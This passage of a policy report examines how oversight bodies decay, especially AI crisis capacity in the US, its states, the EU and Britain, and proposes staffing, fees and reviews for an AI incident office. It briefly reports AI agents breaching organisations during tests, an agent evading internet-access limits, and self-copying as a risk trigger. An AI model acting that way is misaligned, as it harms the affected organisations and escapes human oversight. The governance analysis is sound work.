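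Opponents would object to approving any of the easing. Coffee cites Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crisis, which had between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets. He thinks stress tests and stricter capital rules might have exposed its weakness sooner. The tests might also have missed it, as later ones missed the danger of rising interest rates.

### The directorate merger

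The 2018 merger fails the test of evidence, so it was erosion, though probably on a small scale. It might still have been a fairly safe experiment, because a president could restore the directorate in a day. But the ability to reverse a change is useful only if officials are willing to use it, and the White House did not restore the senior post even when senators asked for it in February 2020.

Tim Morrison, who led the merged team, would deny that the merger lost anything, but Beth Cameron, who led the old team, would call the loss serious. Nobody has measured the loss, so its size is a matter of judgment.

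### OPPR's vacancy

OPPR is the clearest loss of protection of the four. Nobody knows what share of the loss it would avert, but it costs so little that the calculation is still useful. With the illustrative 2 percent risk and $10 trillion loss, the office would be worth the $6.8 million its first director wanted if it averted 0.0034 percent of the loss, or about $1 in every $29,000. If the risk and the loss were each ten times smaller, it would still need to avert only 0.34 percent.

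Emptying the office also ended some of the monitoring that could have shown whether this was a mistake, including the director's reports to Congress.

By August 2025 almost all the biosecurity staff elsewhere in the White House had left too, which weakens the administration's likely defense that other staff there took over the work. Skeptics argue more persuasively that 20 coordinators may avert nothing if the President ignores them. That would be a reason to ask Congress to repeal the statute, but not to leave it in force with nobody to carry it out.

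### The CFPB cuts

The CFPB is harder to judge by the same rule because it mostly protects people from frequent small losses. Illegal fees cost borrowers money every year, so researchers can learn more about the CFPB from refunds and complaints than they can about a pandemic office. But people also disagree about how much credit borrowers should give up for protection, and counting refunds can't settle that.

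Congress's lower funding cap is a debatable policy choice rather than clear erosion. An elected Congress may decide to spend less on consumer protection, and the new cap was still high enough to pay the current staff. But Senate Republicans had first tried to set the cap at zero, so the final figure is weak evidence that the agency needed so much less money.

Russell Vought's decision to stop requesting money was erosion, because he made it nine months before giving Congress an estimate of what the agency's legal duties would cost. The near halt in new enforcement cases also points to erosion. State attorneys general can bring many of the same cases, but how well they protect borrowers varies by state.

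Supporters of the cuts would say that voters had chosen less regulation, and that the agency had made loans harder to get under its previous director, Rohit Chopra. Critics would count even the lower cap as erosion, because nobody had shown that the risk to consumers had fallen.

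## AI crisis capacity in late 2026 and how each part could be undone

No federal statute creates a body to handle AI emergencies in the United States. The country relies on a small testing center, an executive order, a voluntary accord and a task force. The President or his appointees could end most of these without a vote in Congress. Some states and the European Union have laws that are harder to undo, although the EU has already postponed part of its own.

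### The federal testing center

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The institute remained after President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and refocused it on national security and helping industry. By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

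Testing continued after the first renaming. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models to the center.

Its leadership has been less stable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run both NIST and the center. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

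Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Like the staffing rule for OPPR, this sets a maximum but no minimum.

A bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the center into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on technical experts. Lewis's findings suggest that a statute would help the center survive but do less to keep the director's post filled.

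The center's experts may also move elsewhere. In October, The Information reported a plan to transfer three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the President's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money from being closer to the President. Critics told ABC News they feared that officials would change or hide findings to please the technology industry. OPPR is a discouraging precedent because moving some of its work to the National Security Council did not keep that work staffed.

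### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order on government access to advanced AI models. Companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to qualify. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, depends on available funding from Congress, and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

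A later president could revoke the order, but it could also fail while still in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The report also found that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the software-flaw clearinghouse that the order required it to form.

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, where the risk of a year-long continuing resolution this fiscal year has risen, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Such a resolution mostly extends the previous year's funding and usually prevents agencies from starting new programs.

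The administration has gone beyond voluntary measures at least once, by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A president may therefore be able to act quickly without a new law, but the June order does not require a president to act.

### The accord, the task force and the channel to China

The newest measures followed incidents that became public from July 2026 on. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

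On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company is supposed to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest.

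The companies agreed on dates at a White House meeting on December 3, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by January 31 as well. It is therefore too early to judge whether they are keeping their promises.

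The accord is voluntary, but breaking it could have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter warns that a company ignoring its public commitments could face a deceptive-practices case, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if it misled investors. The Federal Trade Commission would be the obvious federal agency to bring a deception case. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can fire its members at will, so enforcement may depend on whether the President wants it.

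Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its other members include the FTC's chair and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*). The Force has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*). It is also expected to examine how the government learns of AI incidents and whether it could respond better with its existing powers (STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026).

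Like the pandemic directorate, the Force exists because a president wanted it, and a president could close it in a day. It could also become inactive after delivering its report. Clayton already has a full-time job running the intelligence agencies, and Raman has one at NIST. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department added its own task force on November 5 to work with Clayton against foreign and criminal misuse of AI. An attorney general could disband that task force just as easily.

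In September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States also announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. Either government can stop using it without formally withdrawing. China suspended several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore them until November 2023. If the AI channel also closed during a political dispute, it could be unavailable when an AI incident made the dispute worse.

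### State laws and federal preemption

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on companies that develop the most advanced AI models. California's law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report. Only a state legislature can repeal these laws, but Congress can override them through preemption.

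In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then tried to limit these laws without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and he also cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the President nor the FTC has the authority to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

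The administration can also discourage states from passing laws. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like California's law. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a seat in the state Senate and plans to reintroduce the bill.

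Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The 2024 law was mainly about discrimination, and the governor had signed it with reservations, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

The leading preemption bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan, the Democrat who also sponsored the pandemic preparedness bill. It would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. California's law depends heavily on risk disclosure and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,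 2026).

Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wants one standard for all 50 states and says that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His complaint is reasonable for many state AI laws but weak for California's, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), would accept a national standard if it matched the strongest state protections.

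A single federal law might well work better than several state laws while an administration was willing to enforce it, but a later administration could weaken enforcement everywhere at once. Under the present system, that would take separate decisions by officials in several states.

### Europe and Britain

The European Commission has stronger legal powers over AI companies than any American body described here. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, test the models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine the companies up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. Its AI Office does most of this work. The Commission created the office by its own decision in 2024 and could reorganize it, but the powers come from the EU's AI Act, and removing them would take a new law approved by the European Parliament and the member governments.

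Those same bodies already amended the act in July 2026, when they postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Many of these duties were to begin in August 2026 and now start in December 2027. Those for AI in products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. That is a fair reason for one delay, but a second would be harder to justify.

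The postponement did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, which matter more in an emergency than the postponed rules. A bigger danger is that the Commission won't use those powers, as happened with the Financial Stability Oversight Council's power to designate firms. Most of the leading developers are American, and the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European technology rules.

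Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. It is part of a government department and no statute establishes it, so ministers could merge or shrink it without a new law. They changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Ministers could also cut its funding in a spending review, and the lost expertise would take years to rebuild.

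### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies can drop their commitments with even less procedure. Anthropic's scaling policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would encourage government rules, but governments had moved more slowly than it expected. It also thought there were some safeguards that one company could not achieve alone.

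Anthropic argued that pausing alone would avert little of the loss, not that the risk had fallen. That is a legitimate argument for recalibration and may be correct. However, the company was judging a promise that could have cost it a lot of money, and nobody outside had to approve the change. The new policy requires regular public risk reports, which are only a partial substitute because they can alert people to a danger but don't stop development.

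California's law gives such policies some legal force because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. The developer can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Fixed thresholds and changing methods

Many AI laws decide which models they cover using a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law and the FRONTIER Act set it at 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, poses a "systemic risk".

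These thresholds are vulnerable to policy drift because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Suppose a model needs 3 × 10^26 operations to become good at designing cyberattacks, and better methods halve that number every year. Two years later, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with 0.75 × 10^26 operations, and California's law would not cover it, even though no legislator had voted to exempt it. After five years, an equally dangerous model would also fall below the EU's threshold.

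Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. California counts later rounds of training toward a model's training total, but not the computing used to answer questions. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can gain abilities that its own training total does not reflect.

Drift can also make a law too broad. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train harmless models above 10^26 operations and ask for a higher threshold, as mid-sized banks did. Legislators who raise it could exempt dangerous models as well.

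Both California and the EU anticipated the problem. From 2027, California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, though only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below its threshold. It can also adjust the threshold without a full new law, which means it could relax the rule.

The NSA's tests avoid this kind of drift because they measure what a model can do. But they are classified, so outsiders would have trouble finding out if officials set the threshold too high or let the tests become outdated.

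A new legal definition could also change what existing laws cover. Trump's order on terminology gave his science adviser until late November to propose a definition of "super intelligence" for federal law. If Congress adopted a definition narrower than the current one for AI, laws that rely on the current one could cover fewer systems.

### The likeliest losses

The table matches each part to the ways it could most easily be lost, as of early December 2026.

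| Part | Legal basis | Money | Who can end it | Likeliest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Commerce Department decision | Up to $10 million a year from Congress | Commerce Secretary | Vacancy, defunding or reorganization |
| Testing before release | Executive order | Existing agency budgets | President | Unused powers, if companies stop taking part |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Companies' own | Each signer, for itself | Unused commitments |
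| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential decision | None announced | President | Reorganization or vacancy |
| US–China channel | Announcement after a summit | None announced | Either government | Disuse |
| State laws | State statutes | Varies by state | State legislatures, or Congress | Amendment, preemption or drift |
| EU powers over AI models | AI Act | Mainly the EU budget | European Parliament and member governments | Unused powers, amendment or drift |
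| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision | Department's budget | Ministers | Defunding or reorganization |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Company policy | Company's own | Anthropic | Amendment |

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 3, 2027. They won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A federal law that overrides stronger state rules is therefore unlikely in the next two years. A strong federal law is also unlikely, because Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Obernolte's bill on the testing center will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the new Congress meets.

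The new majority can make neglect more visible. Committee chairs will be able to demand CAISSI's unpublished reports and question officials about the accord. Democrats have signaled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess serious AI failures quickly through its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. But a caucus has no budget of its own and cannot compel a company to answer.

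Public concern is high for now. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, although some may have been thinking of electricity bills. Downs would expect that concern to fade. Lewis's findings suggest that the Super Intelligence Force will be especially vulnerable in January 2029. Trump created it while Republicans controlled both the White House and Congress, and Democrats could control both after the 2028 election.

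## Designing AI crisis capacity that survives loss of attention

Congress could write AI crisis capacity into law, but OPPR shows that an office established by law can still have no staff. An AI body would be harder to neglect if it received funding and cases automatically, without its director's approval, and if outsiders could see when posts were vacant, though a hostile director could still do the work badly.

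### A statute with a minimum staff

A statute can set a minimum number of staff and a deadline for filling the top post, and it can name an official who takes over if the President misses that deadline. It can also require the office to publish its vacancies every month. The law that created OPPR has none of these provisions.

The Cyber Safety Review Board shows why a statute matters. In *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), the Department of Homeland Security, which ran the board, asked Congress to write it into law. Congress did not pass the bill, and the department dismissed every member of the board less than two years after proposing it.

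An agency can lose staff quickly when it has no required minimum staffing level. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in the latest count given in MeriTalk's *Mullin*. The administration's 2027 budget proposed cutting nearly 900 more positions, although the homeland security secretary told Congress he wanted to recruit about 600 people. In November, Senate appropriators proposed staffing protections for the agency, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

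But a staffing minimum doesn't guarantee that the positions will be filled. For several years in the 2010s, Congress required the Border Patrol to have at least 21,370 agents, but by the end of 2016 it had fewer than 20,000 because it could not replace agents as fast as they left. A director could also meet the minimum with people who have the wrong skills, so the law should set separate minimums for investigators and engineers. At about $326,000 per employee, the rate implied by the NTSB's budget request, 60 people would cost just under $20 million a year, even when they had little to do.

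Vacancy reports cost almost nothing, but they help only if somebody reads them. They may also be easier to enforce than a staffing rule. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over information they said the law entitled them to, but later rulings have made such suits harder to bring.

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, proposes another protection against vacancies. It would create an AI Risk Board at NIST to develop tests for dangerous abilities. Agency heads would choose the first members, for terms of up to three years. If a member left early, the chair would nominate a replacement and the other members would vote. An administration therefore couldn't empty the board just by declining to appoint anyone.

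However, Warner's bill would still let the Commerce Secretary remove any new board member by refusing them access to classified information. The section on the board also sets no minimum budget or staff.

### Fees that the director does not set

Under this design, the law fixes the office's total income, and a formula divides the bill among large AI developers. The Treasury collects the money and pays the office every quarter. The FDIC's premiums show that charges to an industry can fund an agency for decades. The CFPB's experience shows why the office's head should not decide how much to request.

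An agency that charges fees still needs annual appropriations unless the law exempts it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fees cover nearly all of its budget, but Congress decides each year how much the commission may spend.

New York will soon test part of the idea. Its AI law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that developers will fund, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Each large developer will pay a proportional share, according to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. But the State Senate says the office will assess the fees itself, so a reluctant head might be able to keep them low.

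Charging each company a proportional share of a fixed total protects the office's income if one of its few payers drops out. The highest tier in the FRONTIER Act, the leading preemption bill, would cover roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. If the total is $30 million and five companies pay $6 million each, then when one leaves the business, the other four pay $7.5 million each and the office still collects $30 million. With a flat fee per company, it would lose a fifth of its income.

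The cost to these companies would be small. A developer at the bottom of that tier would have spent $10 billion on AI development over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, and $6 million is less than 0.2 percent of that annual amount.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a similar levy for an independent body that would judge AI companies' answers about who can halt their work. The companies and large investors would pay into a shared account that somebody else administers. Supporters would have to commit two years of funding before the body published its first judgment, so that it would not immediately lose its income over an unwelcome finding. The paper's test of independence is "Who can remove a member, and who pays them."

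*Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines how outsiders could detect AI systems escaping control, recommends multi-year funding from outside the industry instead. It warns that many of the organizations best placed to monitor AI companies rely on short grants and depend on the companies themselves. This is a strong objection to voluntary payments but a weaker one to a compulsory fee, which a company can't withhold after a critical report.

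### Work between emergencies

Federal law requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, so its members can't choose to investigate fewer of them. Its staff fell from 445 in fiscal 2024 to 412 in June 2025, but it continued to receive new cases.

Two bills from 2026 would create a comparable board for AI and cyber incidents. They differ most in how much work they would guarantee.

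Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 18. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, with no power to regulate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board would publish its criteria for choosing cases, and Congress would oversee it regularly, but each investigation would need a majority vote, as ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports. The board could therefore decline every case. It would also depend on CISA, which has lost more than a quarter of its staff.

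In September, Senator Edward Markey proposed an independent five-member board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks. It could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. It would also study near misses and run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. These duties would give it more regular work than major incidents alone would. The President would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President could probably also dismiss them.

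*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system that would produce a steadier supply of incidents. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the release is safe enough. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help anyone break into a power company's network. If a tester got the model to help, the developer would have to report it, even if no attack had taken place.

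Companies may hide near misses from a body that can punish them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points to NASA's confidential system for aviation safety reports, which exists because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends separating investigators from both companies and regulators, because otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. The EU's AI Act does not fully separate them, since it requires companies to investigate serious incidents themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also found no specific duty for providers of AI systems to report the results.

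Officials can use drills to practice between real cases, but they tend to rehearse the last disaster. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that 12 of the 15 national scenarios the federal disaster agency once used involved terrorism. They suggest choosing scenarios by varying three features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which gives eight combinations for each type of threat. Officials would then ask, for each scenario, whether the government has the people and legal powers to respond in time.

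In a pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found that coordination between agencies and joint action with other countries were useful under nearly every set of priorities. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated were indispensable, so lacking just one could make the response fail. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so these results mainly show what the method can do.

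AI companies could help by sharing the accident scenarios they develop internally, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests. Regular drills and investigations cost more than keeping an office that waits for a crisis. They can also become paperwork if officials only count them and never check whether anyone fixed the problems they uncover.

### The same duty in several governments

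If developers must report incidents to federal, state and European officials, oversight can continue even if one office stops working. The CFPB example partly supports this design, because state attorneys general could still bring many of the cases the agency dropped.

If three offices were each inactive a fifth of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three would be inactive at once only 0.8 percent of the time. Simultaneous inactivity is more likely than that because the same companies lobby all three offices and Congress can override the states. A draft federal framework from June would override state laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Even a temporary override could last long enough for a state office to lose its staff.

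Officials may also do less because they assume someone else is watching. Silicon Valley Bank had both a state and a federal supervisor, and neither made it fix its problems in time.

The main burden on companies is filing duplicate reports under different deadlines. New York's and California's deadlines already differ, and a House bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would add a federal report due within seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Governments could keep separate powers while accepting the same form. Warner's bill already calls for standard formats and a single identifier for each incident, although reporting to its database would be voluntary.

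Public tools can also outlast the office that made them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the mandate of Britain's AI Security Institute changed twice in 15 months, while its testing software, Inspect, remained free for anyone to use. However, such tools don't give a government the power to make a company hand over a model.

### Thresholds that update on a schedule

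Fixed thresholds can become too low or too high over time, as happened with the $50 billion threshold for banks and the computing thresholds for AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends thresholds that officials can easily update, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would require regular updates. Both recommendations still depend on officials to make the updates.

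A law can deal with this by stating what happens when officials miss the date. For example, it might set the limit at 10^26 operations and halve it every January unless a technical panel has published evidence for a different figure. After three years without a decision, the limit would be 1.25 × 10^25. Such a rule could soon cover many harmless models, so the panel would need the power to exempt models that pass a test.

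Spending thresholds can become outdated, just as computing thresholds can. The FRONTIER Act would place stricter duties on developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have at least $50 million in revenue. Some developers could escape those duties as better methods made the same work cheaper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such measures as imperfect but easier to administer and more predictable for companies than direct judgments about risk.

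Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department choose which models the law covers based on their abilities. That avoids relying on a number that could become outdated, but a department that opposed the law could choose no models. An automatic limit based on computing would be a useful backup. Companies would have less certainty because the limit would change, so they should know each new figure some months before it applies.

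### Reviews that keep the safeguard by default

Some proposed AI programs would expire automatically. Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* to create a testing program at the Energy Department. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisTrack, though it would also have to produce a plan for permanent federal oversight. MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomed the bill as an "institutional foundation" in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025).

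An expiry date could end the program through neglect, as happened to the core of the pandemic preparedness law. Breyer's compulsory review, which keeps a program unless Congress votes to change it, would suit an AI office better. Congress could hold the review every five years, with advice from an outside panel. At the NTSB's cost per employee, a panel with ten staff would cost about $3 million for a year's work. The review could still become a formality, especially if the panel's members expected jobs in the industry or the office.

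Five years between reviews may also be too long for AI. Mengesha and colleagues propose reopening plans whenever conditions reach agreed "signposts", and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* proposes using incident reports to trigger reviews. A law could set a deadline for the next review and list events that would bring it forward, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers.

The default also matters in individual decisions. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would require the NSA to review powerful models before release. But MeriTalk reports that a company could release its model if the government missed the review deadline. An administration could therefore end the reviews in practice by leaving the NSA short of reviewers. If companies instead had to wait until the review was finished, an understaffed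 agency could block every new model. Allowing a limited release in the meantime would avoid both extremes.

### One office over eight years

Suppose Congress creates an AI Incident Office that must employ at least 60 people and receives $30 million a year in fees from developers. The office keeps any money it doesn't spend. It must investigate every serious incident and near miss that developers report, run two drills a year and publish its vacancies monthly. New York's office receives the same reports. At the NTSB's cost per employee, 60 staff would cost $19.5 million a year, leaving $10.5 million for computing, outside experts and drills.

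| | Years 1–2: hostile director | Year 3: budget cut | Years 4–8: no serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $30 million a year | $18 million | $18 million a year |
| Staff | 40 | 40 | 60 for two years, then about 40 |
| Investigations | Continue, but late and weak | Continue with less outside help | Continue if companies report near misses |
| Vacancy reports | Show 20 empty posts | Show 20 empty posts | Show when the office shrinks again |
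| New York's office | Continues | Continues unless Congress overrides it | Depends on the state |

If the director thinks the office shouldn't exist, he could choose not to replace twenty people who leave. But he can't refuse the money, so the office would save about $6.5 million a year and have $13 million in reserve after two years. A company hacked by an AI agent could ask a court to order the investigation report that the law requires. No one has as strong a legal claim over OPPR, but a judge could only make the director publish a report and couldn't ensure its quality.

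In year three, a party that controls Congress and the White House passes a budget bill. The bill still charges developers $30 million but gives the office only $18 million and uses the other $12 million to reduce the deficit. Congress similarly diverted some of the Patent Office's fees to other uses for years. The cut looks harmless because the director has refused to hire, and the office's 40 employees cost only $13 million.

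The damage appears in year four, when a better director fills all 60 posts, which cost more than the office's entire income. Drills and computing add $5 million, bringing her spending to $24.5 million a year. The reserve covers the shortfall for two years, and then she has to shrink the office to about 40 people, below the legal minimum. The original law should have required the fees to cover the minimum staff, so that Congress could not cut one without openly cutting the other.

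During the five quiet years, developers report ten near misses a year, and the office completes 50 investigations and ten drills. If 12 percent of employees leave each year, only about half of the original staff will remain at the end, even before the cuts. But the newcomers will have had practice, which they would not have gotten from casework in an office that waited for disasters, because it would have had no cases.

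After several calm years, companies might start to classify near misses as ordinary software faults and stop reporting them to the federal office and New York's. To find these cases, the federal office would need the power to inspect a sample of companies' internal records.

### Objections to making the office hard to change

Critics worry about locking in rules for a technology that changes quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that even thresholds designed to adjust have problems, and that society may need a different system once advanced AI is established. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that overly specific rules can become a trap. Comparisons with banking and disease are also limited, because AI methods can change within months and, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes,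 AI safety goals may be ambiguous.

This is a good argument against writing technical rules into a statute. It is a weaker argument against using the statute to guarantee the office's staff, income and duty to investigate, because the office would need those whatever methods developers used. But Congress could still create the wrong kind of office, and a review every five years would be a slow way to find out.

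Capture is a more serious risk for a body funded by companies' fees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings institutions before 2008, depended on fees from institutions that could switch to another regulator. Washington Mutual alone supplied more than a tenth of the office's income. Congress abolished the office in the Dodd-Frank Act. A fixed, compulsory fee removes the reason to please a large payer if companies can't choose who oversees them.

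The industry would still have influence through people. Many AI experts have worked for the companies or hope to, and Warner's board would include some who still work for them. The Washington Times (2024) reported the same difficulty with the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose potential members often moved between government and business. Excluding all such people would leave Warner's board short of expertise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that a body also gains legitimacy from broad participation, so complete separation from the industry would reduce that legitimacy. Disclosure and strict rules on who may vote seem more practical than a ban.

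The objection about democratic control is the hardest to answer. Automatic funding and a minimum staff are meant to make it hard for a later government to shrink the office, even if voters want it smaller. Congress could still change the law, and a compulsory vote every five years would give it a regular chance to do so. But a president could veto the change, so an ineffective office might survive for a long time.

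That may be acceptable for an office that investigates and publishes, costs about nine cents per American and can't issue orders. It would be much harder to accept for emergency powers. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A mistaken order could disrupt hospitals and businesses within hours, so officials who answer to voters should decide whether to give one, even if their advisers have more secure jobs.
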